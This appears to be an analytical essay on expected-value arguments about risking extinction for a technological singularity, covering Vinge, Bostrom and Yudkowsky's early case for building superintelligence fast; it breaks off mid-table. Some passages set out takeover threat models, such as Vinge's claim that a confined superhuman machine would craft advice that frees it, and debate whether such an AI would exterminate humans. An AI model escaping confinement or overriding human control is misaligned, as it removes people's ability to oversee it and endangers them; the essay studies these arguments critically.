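# Human survival and the technological singularity: the expected-value arguments and their critics

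## The choice and the arithmetic used to weigh it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which people use technology to create an intelligence greater than their own, changing the world in ways nobody could have planned for. It might end disease and ageing, or it might kill everybody. Since the 1990s, futurists and transhumanists (people who want to use technology to overcome humanity's biological limits) have therefore argued about whether to keep the civilisation we have or accept some risk to it for a chance at something better.

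Many writers on the singularity tried to settle the choice by calculating expected value. They put a value on each outcome, multiplied it by their estimate of its probability, and compared the totals. The calculation is short and can give startling answers, for instance that a gamble with a nine-in-ten chance of extinction is worth taking. Whether to believe such an answer depends on the values and probabilities used.

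### Vinge's Singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, set out the idea of the singularity in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four possible routes: a computer could become superhumanly intelligent, a large network and its users could do so together, the link between a person and a machine could grow so close that the user counts as superhuman, or biologists could find ways to improve the human intellect directly. The first three routes depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his dates mostly on the steady progress of hardware.

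The runaway comes from feedback, as each machine designs a better one. The statistician I. J. Good had pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity would also design better machines than people can. Vinge expected each round to take less time than the one before. He compared this to the rise of humans. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while people can try things out in their heads thousands of times faster, and he thought a superhuman mind would have a similar advantage over us. Good had made his forecast on the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Vinge thought a superhuman machine would not be our tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

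Vinge allowed that the Singularity might never happen. Some researchers in 1992 suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, in which case the computers of the day fell short of a brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude. But if the Singularity was possible at all, Vinge saw no way to avoid it. He argued that every advance in automation gives its owner an economic or military edge, so banning such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first." He had little faith in safeguards either. He thought a confined machine that ran a million times faster than its captors would, over some years of its own time, surely come up with advice that happened to set it free. Built-in rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable than its unrestricted rivals, and human competition would favour the rivals.

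Vinge listed the physical extinction of the human race among the possible results of the singularity. He added that extinction might not be the scariest, since greater minds might keep human-level ones as components, each devoted to a single task. The best case he could imagine included immortality, with humans becoming their own successors. He thought people still had some freedom to choose the conditions under which the singularity starts, but that, as with the small push that starts an avalanche, it may be hard to know which choice is right.

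Vinge did no calculation and gave no odds for the good outcome against the bad. He also doubted that the new era would fit "the classical frame of good and evil", which makes it hard to assign it a numerical value. His later talks sound somewhat more hopeful. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) called the Singularity the "most likely non-catastrophic outcome" for the near future. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary of that talk, he was not convinced that artificial intelligences would exterminate humanity. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he had warned that the Singularity could itself be catastrophic and asked what might make the bad versions less likely.

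### The terms of the calculation

An action's expected value is the sum of its possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. A ticket that has a one-in-ten chance of paying £50, and otherwise pays nothing, has an expected value of £5. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström calculates that releasing an AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He gives that figure serious weight but doesn't let it decide the matter alone, because theorists still dispute how to treat tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes. They disagree about fanaticism, the view that any sure good is worse than some tiny probability of a sufficiently large good.

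The probabilities in these sums are subjective. They express how likely a person thinks an outcome is, given what that person knows, and for a singularity there are no past cases to count. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), gives the example of the first atomic bomb test. Some people feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as a risk because the people who had to decide could only go by what they knew at the time.

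Bostrom's paper also defined existential risk as a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. A virus that killed everyone would be an existential disaster, but a world war fought with conventional weapons would not, however horrible, because humanity could eventually recover.

Background risk is the chance of death or extinction that remains if nobody attempts a singularity. Nuclear war could still destroy civilisation in a world without superintelligence (a mind far more capable than any human in nearly all fields). Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that 170,000 people already die every day. He concludes that no risk-free baseline exists, and compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation, who may die during surgery but will die without it.

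The sum also depends on whose gains and losses are counted. On the impersonal view, possible future people count, including those who will exist only if we act in a certain way. On the person-affecting view, only people who exist or will exist anyway count; Bostrom's 2026 paper narrows this to people now alive. Bostrom's 2002 paper gives the example of a smooth, safe transition to a posthuman civilisation eighty years from now. On the impersonal view, this is close to the best thing that could happen, but if only people now alive count, it is nearly a total loss, because almost all of them will have died before it arrives. Bostrom left the choice between the two views open.

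### The break-even formula

Suppose we can either gamble on a singularity or refuse it for good. The success probability p is the estimated chance that an attempted singularity turns out well by the author's own standard, and V is the value of that success. Failure means extinction and has value 0. Refusing has value S, the worth of the civilisation we would keep.

The expected value of the gamble is p × V + (1 − p) × 0, which is just pV. The gamble therefore wins when

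pV > S, or equivalently p > S/V.

The chance of catastrophe is 1 − p, so gambling has a higher expected value than refusing when that chance is below 1 − S/V. At exactly 1 − S/V, the break-even risk, the two expected values are equal.

| Value of success | Success probability needed | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| V = 2S | 50% | 50% |
| V = 10S | 10% | 90% |
| V = 1,000S | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Only the ratio of S to V matters, so the result is the same whether a writer counts lives, years or units of happiness. If V is no greater than S, no risk is worth taking. The break-even risk levels off quickly as the ratio grows. Someone who thinks a good singularity is ten times as valuable as the present civilisation is committed to accepting a risk of up to 90 per cent of losing everything, and making the singularity a hundred times more valuable again adds less than ten percentage points. Bostrom's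 97 per cent threshold, published in 2026, comes from the same formula, with value measured in expected years of life.

The calculation also assumes that failure has a value of zero, but it could be worse than that, as Vinge's remark about fates worse than extinction suggests. If failure has a negative value, −F, the gamble is worth taking only if the probability of success is above (S + F)/(V + F). If V = 10S and failure would be as bad as success would be good, F is also 10S. The required probability then rises from 10 to 55 per cent, and the break-even risk falls from 90 to 45 per cent.

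### Where writers disagree

The main arguments since the 1990s differ mostly in the figures they use for the value V, the probability p, and the value S of refusing, and in the options they include.

V depends heavily on who counts. When Häggström repeats his one-in-a-million calculation with Bostrom's estimate that 10^16 people could yet live on Earth, the expected toll rises from 8,000 to 10 billion. Counting future people doesn't automatically favour the gamble, because a civilisation that refuses a singularity may also have a great many descendants. The impersonal view can therefore raise both S and V, and the break-even risk changes only if the ratio of S to V changes.

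The formula can be run backwards to infer how someone values the two futures from the risk they would accept. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson put his own limit at 2 per cent and would not consider a lower chance of extinction a good enough reason to halt AI development. If 2 per cent is a break-even risk, then S/V is 0.98, and the future with advanced AI is worth only about 2 per cent more than the future without it. Aaronson probably does not believe this. A limit that low may instead reflect a reluctance to stake everything at once, which a plain expected-value calculation leaves out.

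Estimates of p vary widely. In Bostrom's 2026 account, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares regard doom from superintelligence as almost certain, while Häggström puts the current risk in double-digit percentages. Some published figures measure something other than p. In 2002 Bostrom thought it misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25 per cent, but his figure covered engineered diseases, nuclear war and runaway nanotechnology as well as badly programmed superintelligence, so subtracting it from one does not give p. An estimate of p also has to cover the whole venture. Häggström warns against applying a limit like Aaronson's to each new AI model separately, because with an independent 2 per cent risk of extinction per release, extinction becomes more likely than survival by the thirty-fifth release.

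S is easy to set too high, because the present civilisation feels safe to people living in it. If its survival were assured and it were worth half as much as a good singularity, the break-even risk would be 50 per cent. If it had only an even chance of surviving without a singularity, and its destruction counted as 0, S would halve and the break-even risk would rise to 75 per cent, even though the singularity would be no better or safer. Vinge's phrase "most likely non-catastrophic outcome" reflects similar reasoning. He thought it very plausible that a world without a Singularity would return to nuclear stand-off, and plausible that such a stand-off would destroy civilisation under environmental stress.

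*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) considers the extreme case, in which the yearly risk of extinction never falls below some fixed level. Humanity is then certain to die out eventually, and any chance of a permanent escape beats refusing forever. The argument also assumes that a successful superintelligence would end the background risk, and that the good years before extinction are worth almost nothing compared with what escape would gain. Bostrom's 2002 definition lowers S in another way, by counting failure ever to reach a posthuman civilisation as an existential disaster in its own right. Permanent refusal therefore counts as a catastrophe before anyone has estimated any of the dangers. Someone who would be content with a long and happy human future has no reason to accept that definition.

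The last disagreement is over which options exist. If Vinge was right that nobody can prevent the Singularity, then refusal is impossible, and comparing pV with S doesn't help us decide what to do. We can only choose among better and worse ways of getting there. Other writers add the option of waiting while research makes success more likely. Suppose p is 80 per cent today and would be 90 per cent in ten years, with a background extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year. Ignoring the value of the ten years themselves, gambling now is worth 0.80V and waiting is worth about 0.99 × 0.90V, or 0.89V. V cancels out of this comparison, so its size, which made the case against refusal look overwhelming, is no reason to hurry.

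Waiting loses more value on the person-affecting view. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die in ten years, nearly 8 per cent of those now alive. Waiting is therefore worth roughly 0.82V, still slightly more than not waiting. If the same improvement took twenty years, waiting would be the worse choice on this view but still clearly the better one on the impersonal view.

Binder's general rule for the impersonal case is to wait as long as the probability of success grows by a larger percentage each year than the background risk reduces the chance of survival. If the danger of launching falls by 10 per cent a year and the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, the best time to launch is when the danger has fallen to about 1 per cent. An actor whose own yearly risk of destruction is ten times higher would launch at about 9 per cent. Binder concludes that a government that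 fears for its own survival may find it rational to gamble while the danger is still too high for humanity as a whole. Spreading a safety technique could then raise the overall risk, if it made the gamble just safe enough to tempt such a government.

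## Yudkowsky's early case for reaching the Singularity at almost any odds, 1996 to 2000

Vinge gave no odds for a good singularity against a bad one, and in the late 1990s Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the odds hardly mattered. As a teenager, he wrote on transhumanist mailing lists and his own web pages that people should build a superintelligence as fast as possible, a view he later rejected. He had two separate reasons for hurrying. He thought nobody knew what was worth wanting, and that it would take a smarter mind to find out. He also expected a new kind of weapon to kill most or all of humanity, perhaps within a decade or two.

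### The interim meaning of life

Yudkowsky (1996) announced his essay *Staring Into the Singularity* on 18 November in a mailing list post titled *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*. He wrote the essay to convince readers that they could not comprehend beings smarter than humans and that discussing life after the Singularity was futile. It also contained an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible.

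Yudkowsky explained his reasoning on 3 December, in *Re: Singularity-worship* (1996). People pursue most goals for the sake of other goals. Someone crosses the room to get a tissue, wants the tissue to blow their nose, and blows their nose to stop an itch. The chain ends there, because evolution made itching unpleasant without any justification. Yudkowsky defined the meaning of life as a goal that justifies itself, and he thought such a goal would hold for every mind. He hadn't found one, so he adopted an interim goal, "Find the Meaning via Singularity". He expected a superintelligence that questioned its own goals to follow the same logic.

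Written out as premises, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Either some goal is valuable in itself, for every possible mind, or nothing is valuable.
2. We don't know what that goal is and may not be clever enough to work it out.
3. A superintelligence could work it out.
4. Having worked it out, the superintelligence would act on it.
5. If nothing is valuable, no choice is better than any other, so that possibility can't count against anything we do.

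The best thing to do now is therefore to create a superintelligence.

One correspondent objected to the idea of a self-justifying goal. He wrote that justification is a relation between two distinct things, so if anything could justify itself, everything could. In a second post under the same title, on 5 December, Yudkowsky (1996) replied that some sentences refer to themselves and others don't, and nobody concludes from this that all of them do. That is a fair answer to the objection, but it shows only that the idea makes sense, not that any such goal exists. He gave the reason why anything exists at all as an example of something self-justifying, but nobody has found that reason either.

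A numerical example illustrates the claim about meaninglessness. Let q be the probability that something is objectively valuable, and suppose that in this case building a superintelligence is worth 10 units more than not building one. If nothing is valuable, the difference is 0. The expected advantage of building is then 10q, which is 9 units if q is 90 per cent and 0.1 units if q is 1 per cent. Because the advantage is positive either way, a person who is nearly sure that life is meaningless should make the same choice as one who is nearly sure that it isn't. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, gave a "moderate probability" to a superintelligence concluding that all goals have zero value and simply stopping. He accepted this and didn't worry about it as long as the probability was below 100 per cent, because it "cancels out" when one decides where to put one's effort.

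The cancellation works only if the meaningless case contributes nothing. Most people would still care whether their children lived even if they became convinced that no goal binds every possible mind. Suppose q is 10 per cent, and that if nothing is objectively valuable, people's own wishes make building a superintelligence 2 units worse than not building one. The expected advantage is then 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 2, or −0.8, so the choice depends on q. Yudkowsky himself came to have a preference that gives the meaningless case a value other than zero. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000; revised April 2001) describes a future he called Apotheosis, in which every human being can grow without limit. He wrote that if no objective morality existed, Apotheosis was the meaning he would choose.

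### Whether a superintelligence would be moral

The argument depends heavily on the premise that a superintelligence would act on the morality it discovered. If so, it would kill us only if killing us were right, and our extinction would be no loss by the only standard that counts. Yudkowsky accepted this in 1996, writing that if our lives turned out to have no objective meaning, he did not, "ethically speaking", care whether superintelligences ground us up for spare atoms.

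Without that premise, the ordinary risk returns. Suppose something is valuable, and there is a probability e that the superintelligence pursues something worthless instead and kills us in the process. The gamble is then worth (1 − e)V, where V is the value of success, and we compare it with S, the value of refusing, as in the break-even formula. The comparison still depends on the probability that the machine is mistaken or indifferent, though not on the probability that life is meaningless.

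Yudkowsky thought e was small because "questions of morality are questions of truth". In *Singularity Analysis* he argued that a mind which keeps redesigning itself will keep the goals it can support with reasons, while a goal that a programmer has merely imposed will eventually fade for good. He gave an 85 per cent chance that there is a point beyond which reasoned goals are certain to replace imposed ones, at least in machines that humans could design. Even without such a point, he thought this outcome nearly certain. In February 1999, in *Re: FAQ Additions (Posthuman mind control)*, he told Bostrom that he had a formal result showing that a goal-reasoning system arrives at the same goals whatever goals it starts with.

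Bostrom had already raised the natural objection in an exchange that Yudkowsky (1998) posted on 6 December. He agreed that a sufficiently intelligent mind should be able to recognise good and bad, but argued that it might not be moved by what it recognised as good, since some very intelligent people are very wicked. He therefore thought the builders of a superintelligence should give it strong moral drives, including a high value on human survival.

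Yudkowsky called imposing values on a machine exactly the wrong answer. He argued that the builders might choose the wrong values, or values that conflicted. A machine with too rigid a definition of "human" might keep people alive forever but forbid them to change themselves, even to relieve their boredom. He gave a 1 per cent chance that imposed values could lead to paradise where the alternative was extermination. He thought the builders should program the machine to look for correct answers itself.

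These are good reasons to think that specifying values is hard, but not evidence that a machine without specified values would find the right ones. A programmer who tells a machine to look for the correct morality still has to decide what would count as finding it, and an error there could grow in the same way as an error in the values. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) already treated benevolence as something that designers have to produce.

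In 1998, Yudkowsky thought humanity's fate depended on whether superintelligences would still need atoms or energy, whether they would value humans, and whether they would upgrade us against our will. If they needed our atoms and saw no value in us, we would die. He saw excellent arguments on both sides of each question and said the arguments changed from month to month. He concluded that he didn't have "the vaguest idea" of the answers and didn't need to know them.

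### Probabilities between 0 and 90 per cent

In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a post of 7 September, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that he had once assumed ethical superintelligences would let him live. He was still sure they would be ethical, but he now accepted that efficiency alone might require them to take people apart. He also accepted that life might be meaningless, and that his work might lead to a painful death for himself, the people he loved and everyone else. He wrote that his "best-guess dedication to the Singularity" was "fairly unaffected" by these probabilities "varying between 0% and 90%".

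For a choice to be that insensitive, the values have to be lopsided. Let d be the probability that a superintelligence kills everybody, V the value of a singularity that we survive, and S the value of refusing one. The break-even formula gave extinction a value of 0, but Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence might be worth something without us, so let W be the value of a world in which it carries on alone. The gamble beats refusing when

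(1 − d)V + dW > S.

The left-hand side changes linearly with d, so a gamble that is better than refusing at risks of 0 and 90 per cent is also better at every risk in between. At 0 per cent, this requires only that V be greater than S. At 90 per cent, it requires that 0.1V + 0.9W be greater than S. If W is 0, a good singularity must be worth more than ten times as much as refusing. If W is at least as great as S, any V above S is enough, and the gamble is better at every risk below 100 per cent.

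Yudkowsky gave reasons to think S was low. Every earlier generation had died, he wrote, and in a billion years humanity was certain to die too, so some generation would eventually have to choose between Singularity and extinction. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, argued that something smarter than us would arise within a few million years anyway, and that our role was to become or create our successors. But eventual extinction does little to lower S, because a civilisation that lasted a billion years would still have been worth a great deal. Its value looks negligible only when compared with a success that lasts forever, which is how Yudkowsky described Apotheosis. If V is infinite, any success probability above zero is high enough, and many people would take that as a sign that the calculation had gone wrong.

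He also had reasons for thinking W high. In the September post he asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died giving birth to something greater. In *The Singularitarian Principles* he went further and supposed we somehow knew that any superintelligence would exterminate us. He thought this "Shiva-Singularity" might still be a goal that all of humanity could share, because dying to create something better seemed to him less pointless than dying of old age or in a war. If W is greater than S, the gamble wins even when d is 100 per cent. But the comparison with old age and war makes it look easier to rank W above S than it is, because a person who refuses a singularity might instead expect a long human future, and would have to think the superintelligence worth more than all the generations in it.

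The insensitivity disappears if the bad outcome can be worse than nothing. Suppose it is a ninth as bad as the good outcome is good, so that W is −V/9. Then 0.1V + 0.9W is 0, and at a risk of 90 per cent no value of V makes the gamble worth taking. Yudkowsky knew that such outcomes were possible. In the December exchange he warned Bostrom that a builder's errors might compound and produce a hell that no one could imagine, and said that he would prefer a quick death. He associated hell with attempts to impose values on a machine, and the risks he let vary between 0 and 90 per cent were those of death and meaninglessness.

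Even someone indifferent about whether to attempt a singularity has reason to care how and when it is attempted. If ten years of preparation would cut the risk of extinction from 90 to 80 per cent, and nothing else would go wrong in the meantime, the expected gain is 0.1 × (V − W). Yudkowsky called the Shiva-Singularity "significantly less attractive" than Apotheosis, so by his own ranking V − W is large and the preparation is valuable, and more so the higher he put V.

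Yudkowsky argued in *The Singularitarian Principles* that delay would not help. A later generation would face the same basic options, and many people then living would die of old age during the wait. He put the world's deaths at 150,000 a day, and wanted all four of his grandparents to live to see Apotheosis. He also argued that any government strong enough to force a long delay would drive the key technologies into secrecy, where rogue states or terrorists would probably control them.

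Bostrom had granted that sooner might be better as a rule of thumb, but he thought it would clearly be more prudent in some cases to take more precautions before launch. Yudkowsky replied that delay always does harm, and that circumstances only affect how much. He asked whether it could ever be better to be stupid than smart with the world at stake. His question assumes that the new intelligence would be working for us, and Bostrom wanted the precautions because he doubted that it would.

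### Navigation

In an appendix to *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) described a more general way of choosing between actions, which he called "navigation". A navigator values each possible future by how well it fulfils a chosen goal, then takes the action with the highest expected value. Yudkowsky concluded that the choice depends on how far an action shifts the probability of a future and how much better one future is than another, not on the absolute probability of a future.

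His illustration has two actions and two futures. One future is a Singularity. The other is "nanowar", a war fought with nanotechnology, meaning machines that work at the scale of molecules. Action A1 leads to nanowar with a probability of 30 per cent and to a Singularity with a probability of 50 per cent. Action A2 leads to nanowar with a probability of 20 per cent and to a Singularity with a probability of 45 per cent. If a Singularity is worth V and nanowar costs N, then

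A1 is worth 0.50V − 0.30N,

A2 is worth 0.45V − 0.20N,

and A1 is better by 0.05V − 0.10N.

A1 adds five percentage points to the chance of a Singularity and ten to the chance of nanowar, so it is the better choice only if the value of a Singularity is more than twice the harm of nanowar (V > 2N).

The percentages also leave a 20 per cent chance under A1, and a 35 per cent chance under A2, that neither event happens, and the sum above gives those futures no value. If the present civilisation continues in them and is worth S, A2 gains 0.15S over A1, so A1 is the better choice only when V is greater than 2N + 3S. A navigator can leave out the S term only if they expect the world to end soon without a Singularity.

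Yudkowsky wrote that he had never done this arithmetic. He thought that getting the relative quantities right to within a factor of ten was enough to give unambiguous advice. He added that navigation is the wrong skill for making the decision if its advice is weak or "sensitive to minor fluctuations in the model of reality".

His own illustration fails that test quite easily. Suppose A1's figures and A2's 20 per cent chance of nanowar are correct, but the estimate of 45 per cent for a Singularity under A2 is slightly off:

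| Chance of a Singularity under A2 | When A1 is better |
|---|---|
| 43% | V > 1.4N |
| 45% | V > 2N |
| 47% | V > 3.3N |
| 49% | V > 10N |
| 51% | Never |

Raising V doesn't make the advice more robust. If a Singularity is a thousand times as good as nanowar is bad, A1 is the better choice when A2's chance of a Singularity is 49 per cent and the worse one when it is 51 per cent. The result depends almost entirely on which action makes a Singularity more likely, rather than on the chance of nanowar. Nobody in 2000 could have estimated the chances of a Singularity to within two percentage points, so Yudkowsky's rule would have required him to set the method aside.

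The method does better when an action changes several probabilities in the same direction. Some transhumanists would have preferred a singularity that began with uploading, or copying a human mind into a computer. Yudkowsky considered whether they should sabotage research on artificial intelligence, supposing for the sake of argument that minds of human origin would be nicer. He concluded that infighting would make both kinds of Singularity less likely and nanowar more likely. (In 1999 he argued over the choice between the two routes with another transhumanist, den Otter.)

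### The nanotechnology deadline

The case for hurrying could also rest on the risk that humanity would destroy itself without superhuman AI. Yudkowsky's post *Re: purpose of AIs*, from December 1999, said that nobody really knew what would come after superhuman AI, but that it was "probably better than sticking with human minds until we manage to blow ourselves up." Whatever their view about the meaning of life, somebody who thinks a good singularity is only twice as valuable as the present civilisation, but gives that civilisation a 90 per cent chance of destroying itself, should accept a risk of up to 95 per cent that the attempt will destroy it.

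In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky projected that nanotechnological weapons would destroy the world if nobody intervened. He expected powerful organisations to develop the military uses at top speed, keep everyone else away from the technology, and use it at once for blackmail or attack. He thought nanoweapons lacked the built-in limitations that made nuclear war unlikely. He therefore didn't think humanity was in a position to be picky "at all" about what kind of Singularity it got.

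The rest of his account is less certain. He admitted that he found it difficult to visualise the descent into chaos and couldn't find an explanation of the stages nanotechnology would pass through or what it could do at each. He thought it likely that most of the Earth's population would become casualties, but gave only "a significant probability" that humanity would die out. The difference matters to the calculation because, if V is twice S, lowering the background risk from 90 to 30 per cent lowers the break-even risk from 95 to 65 per cent.

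Yudkowsky estimated when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and none of the others came first. He put nanotechnology at about 2010, artificial intelligence at 2020 and uploading at 2040. AI would therefore arrive about ten years after nanotechnology unless somebody sped it up. He thought that was feasible because AI was easy to invest in, while uploading was too far behind. He planned to build a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a human and repeatedly redesigns itself. Yudkowsky (2000) announced the plan on 1 January 2000 in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, with a target date of 2010, though the plan itself says that 2005 would be better. A few months earlier, Yudkowsky (1999) had posted a hoped-for timeline in *>H: The next 100 months*, in which a Singularity Institute announces on 6 July 2007 that it is testing an AI.

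The plan's definition of success matches this sense of emergency. Yudkowsky defined the goal, the Singularity, as the existence of at least one greater-than-human mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe and "take the next step into the future". He defined failure as the destruction of all intelligent life in the Solar System. A war with billions of deaths would "probably count as at least a partial failure". On the person-affecting view, such a war would be close to a total failure.

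If nanotechnology came first, the fallback was to put survival stations in space. These had to support life indefinitely, hold enough people to grow into a reasonably large society, exist before the weapons did, and stay out of the line of fire. *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, a mailing-list post of August 1999, has military "goo" (self-copying machines for use as a weapon) arriving three months after nanotechnology, spaceships after six months, and a working lunar colony only after two years. Yudkowsky therefore wanted engineers to design the stations in advance. He also suggested designing a crude seed AI that could run on the extremely powerful computers he expected nanotechnology to provide, and considered this the most effective way to prepare.

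Yudkowsky thought the survival of the species had to come before the survival of individuals, himself included, because if any intelligence survived in the Solar System, somebody would eventually write an AI. This fits poorly with the rest of the plan, because if the stations worked, missing the deadline would only delay the Singularity, and humanity would not have to accept whichever kind came first. Rushing would then need a different justification, such as the number of people who would die during the delay.

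In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky considered the seemingly simpler solution of slowing nanotechnology down. He rejected it partly because a ban in the Western democracies would leave the work to rogue states or terrorist groups. He also expected regulation of one technology to spread to others, including AI. If everybody tried to suppress the technology they feared, people with opposite fears would end up sabotaging each other. And he couldn't rule out that AI hardware would depend on nanotechnology research. He did support efforts to stop dangerous technologies from spreading once they existed, as with nuclear weapons.

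With delay ruled out, Yudkowsky thought people could choose only whether a superweapon or a superintelligence came first. He preferred the superintelligence because it could have a conscience. Bostrom's objection applies here too, since a superintelligence without a conscience would itself be a superweapon.

The target dates of 2005 and 2010 passed without a Singularity or a nanotechnological war. Yudkowsky had also given a 95 per cent chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020, but the kind he feared did not. One missed forecast doesn't prove that the danger was imaginary, and he had allowed that progress might be slower. But his advice to hurry depended on those dates. If he had predicted nanotechnology for 2030 and still predicted AI for 2020, AI would have arrived first without his help, with ten years to spare for the precautions that Bostrom wanted.

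## A 1999 dispute over the odds: artificial intelligence first or mind uploading first

Yudkowsky defended his hurry on the Extropians mailing list, where transhumanists of the 1990s argued about technologies that did not exist yet. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) calls the list the birthplace of today's transhumanist futurism. Vinge debated the singularity there for two weeks in September 1998 with anyone who wanted to join, according to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. From March to August 1999, Yudkowsky's opponent was a participant who wrote as den Otter. Den Otter wanted above all to survive, and he thought the way to do so was to upload himself and become superintelligent before anybody built a superintelligent machine.

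In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined people uploading their minds into computers by learning to model the small units of the brain. Engineers would have to copy these parts accurately but wouldn't need to understand how they produce thought, so uploading could in principle arrive before human-level AI. Yudkowsky expected the first upload to cause a singularity immediately, because he thought one could simply speed up the uploaded person. Den Otter used "uploading" more broadly, to cover a range of implants and enhancements that would gradually make the brain less organic. He disliked the idea of scanning a brain, which he thought would upload only a copy. He granted that uploading was probably harder than AI, and concluded that people should put extra effort into it and strongly discourage attempts to build conscious machines.

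### Den Otter's plan

In March 1999, Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30 per cent chance of "making it" and said this was why he wasn't picky about the kind of Singularity. Den Otter (1999), in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, replied that people had to be picky. He regarded any "Power" (the list's word for a superintelligence) other than oneself as an unacceptable threat, because no human could predict it and everyone would be at its mercy. He would rather have no Singularity than live under posthuman gods. He wrote that a rational person would accept almost any sacrifice to delay the Singularity until able to "transcend himself".

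Yudkowsky answered that if everybody reasoned like this, they would all sabotage one another. If only one human could ever become a Power, each person started with a chance of one in six billion, and he didn't believe anyone could raise it above one in a hundred. To get around this, Den Otter proposed in another post the same day that a group pool its money and brainpower. Its members would all upload at the same moment, because he trusted nobody to go first.

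The argument resumed in July. Hughes (1999), in *IA vs. AI was*, quotes den Otter's view that building a superintelligence and hoping for its benevolence was "reckless to the point of being suicidal", and agrees with him. Yudkowsky replied that he expected nanotechnology in 2015, AI in 2020 and uploading in 2040, though the average person would not be able to upload until 2060. He argued that den Otter would therefore have to prevent a nanotechnological war for 45 years and keep everyone from writing an AI for 40. *The Plan to Singularity* later gave the same dates for AI and uploading but put nanotechnology about five years earlier.

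Den Otter cut those figures to 25 and 20 years because he didn't need to wait for the average person. He meant to be in the first wave of uploads, and he advised his readers to get rich. He also argued that if AI came five years after nanotechnology, as in Yudkowsky's timetable, and nanotechnology was as dangerous as Yudkowsky said, those five years were ample time to wipe out civilisation. He would use AI only as a last resort.

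### The machine that kills nine times in ten

In a passage that Hughes quotes, Yudkowsky then gave den Otter an "extremely optimistic" 1 per cent chance of being among the first six people to upload, and gave AIs an "extremely pessimistic" 10 per cent chance of being benevolent. He concluded that it was ten times better to concentrate on AI.

Den Otter asked whether Yudkowsky would step inside a "machine that kills you 90% of the time" if the other 10 per cent of cases brought perfect bliss. He wrote that the rational thing was to look for better odds. Yudkowsky replied that den Otter was offering worse odds, a 1 per cent chance, and suspected that he preferred it because it looked like something he could increase. Yudkowsky's actual estimate for benevolence was 50 per cent, because the evidence conflicted so badly that one "might as well flip a coin", though on some days it was 10, 30 or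 70 per cent.

For someone who wants only to survive, survival can have a value of 1 and death a value of 0, so the expected value of each plan is the probability of surviving it.

| Option | Yudkowsky's estimate | Den Otter's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Build AI as soon as possible | 50%, on some days 10% | Well below 50% |
| Hold AI back and upload first | About 1% | Up to 50% for those taking part, over 10% for everyone else |
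| Have neither AI nor nanotechnology | Practically zero | No figure |

Yudkowsky's figures favour AI by fifty to one on an ordinary day and by ten to one on a bad one. They would still favour AI if the chance of benevolence were 2 per cent.

Whether to get into den Otter's machine depends on what happens to the people who stay outside. If they go on living normally, the bliss must be worth more than ten ordinary lives by the break-even formula. Yudkowsky denied that anyone could stay outside and live normally. If 99 out of 100 people who refuse the machine also die, a 10 per cent chance of survival is the better option. A low probability of success is no objection to a plan when every alternative has a lower one, so the argument needs a good estimate of the odds for the alternatives.

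Yudkowsky expected that if he did nothing, war would come first, then AI, then uploading. He put his effort into the first of these that he wanted, which was AI. He wrote that he would have been a big fan of uploading if it had come before AI.

Yudkowsky's estimates for the alternatives were weak. His 1 per cent for uploading began as six places among six billion people, or one in a billion, which he multiplied by ten million to be generous. Den Otter saw no reason to stop at six uploads and suggested 600 or 6,000. The figures for AI were also incomplete, because they assumed that someone would build one in time. Yudkowsky thought his chance of doing so before nanotechnology arrived was dropping "into the 30s". If missing that deadline is fatal and the chance of meeting it is 30 per cent, the chance of survival through AI falls to 15 per cent by his estimate on an ordinary day and 3 per cent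 by his estimate on a bad day. Both are still higher than the 1 per cent for uploading, which would need a larger discount because it was expected later.

Hughes remained unconvinced and asked why a superintelligence was likely to be benevolent. Yudkowsky had put the odds at 50 per cent only because he couldn't tell, which gave Hughes no reason to expect benevolence.

### Where the ranking flips

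Den Otter thought war less likely and less deadly than Yudkowsky did. He argued that nobody had fought a nuclear war in the fifty years since the bomb was invented, and that most people would probably survive one. He thought people could build defences against nanotechnology or escape it by going into space, whereas a malevolent AI would kill everybody. He also called the 1 per cent estimate for uploading too pessimistic, partly because AI researchers were influencing the odds. If some of the top researchers switched sides, he said, enhancing human intelligence could easily become the most likely route.

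He never put a number on the chance of war, but it is possible to work out how low it would have to be. Both plans have to get through the years up to 2020. Holding AI back adds the twenty years from 2020 to 2040, so let w be the chance of a fatal war in that time. Let b be the chance that an AI is benevolent, and u the chance that the uploading plan keeps you alive if no war interrupts it. Uploading is the better plan for you when

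(1 − w)u > b.

The table gives the risk of war below which uploading beats AI. "Never" means that uploading doesn't beat AI even with no risk of war.

| Chance that uploading works without a war (u) | b = 10% | b = 30% | b = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Never | Never | Never |
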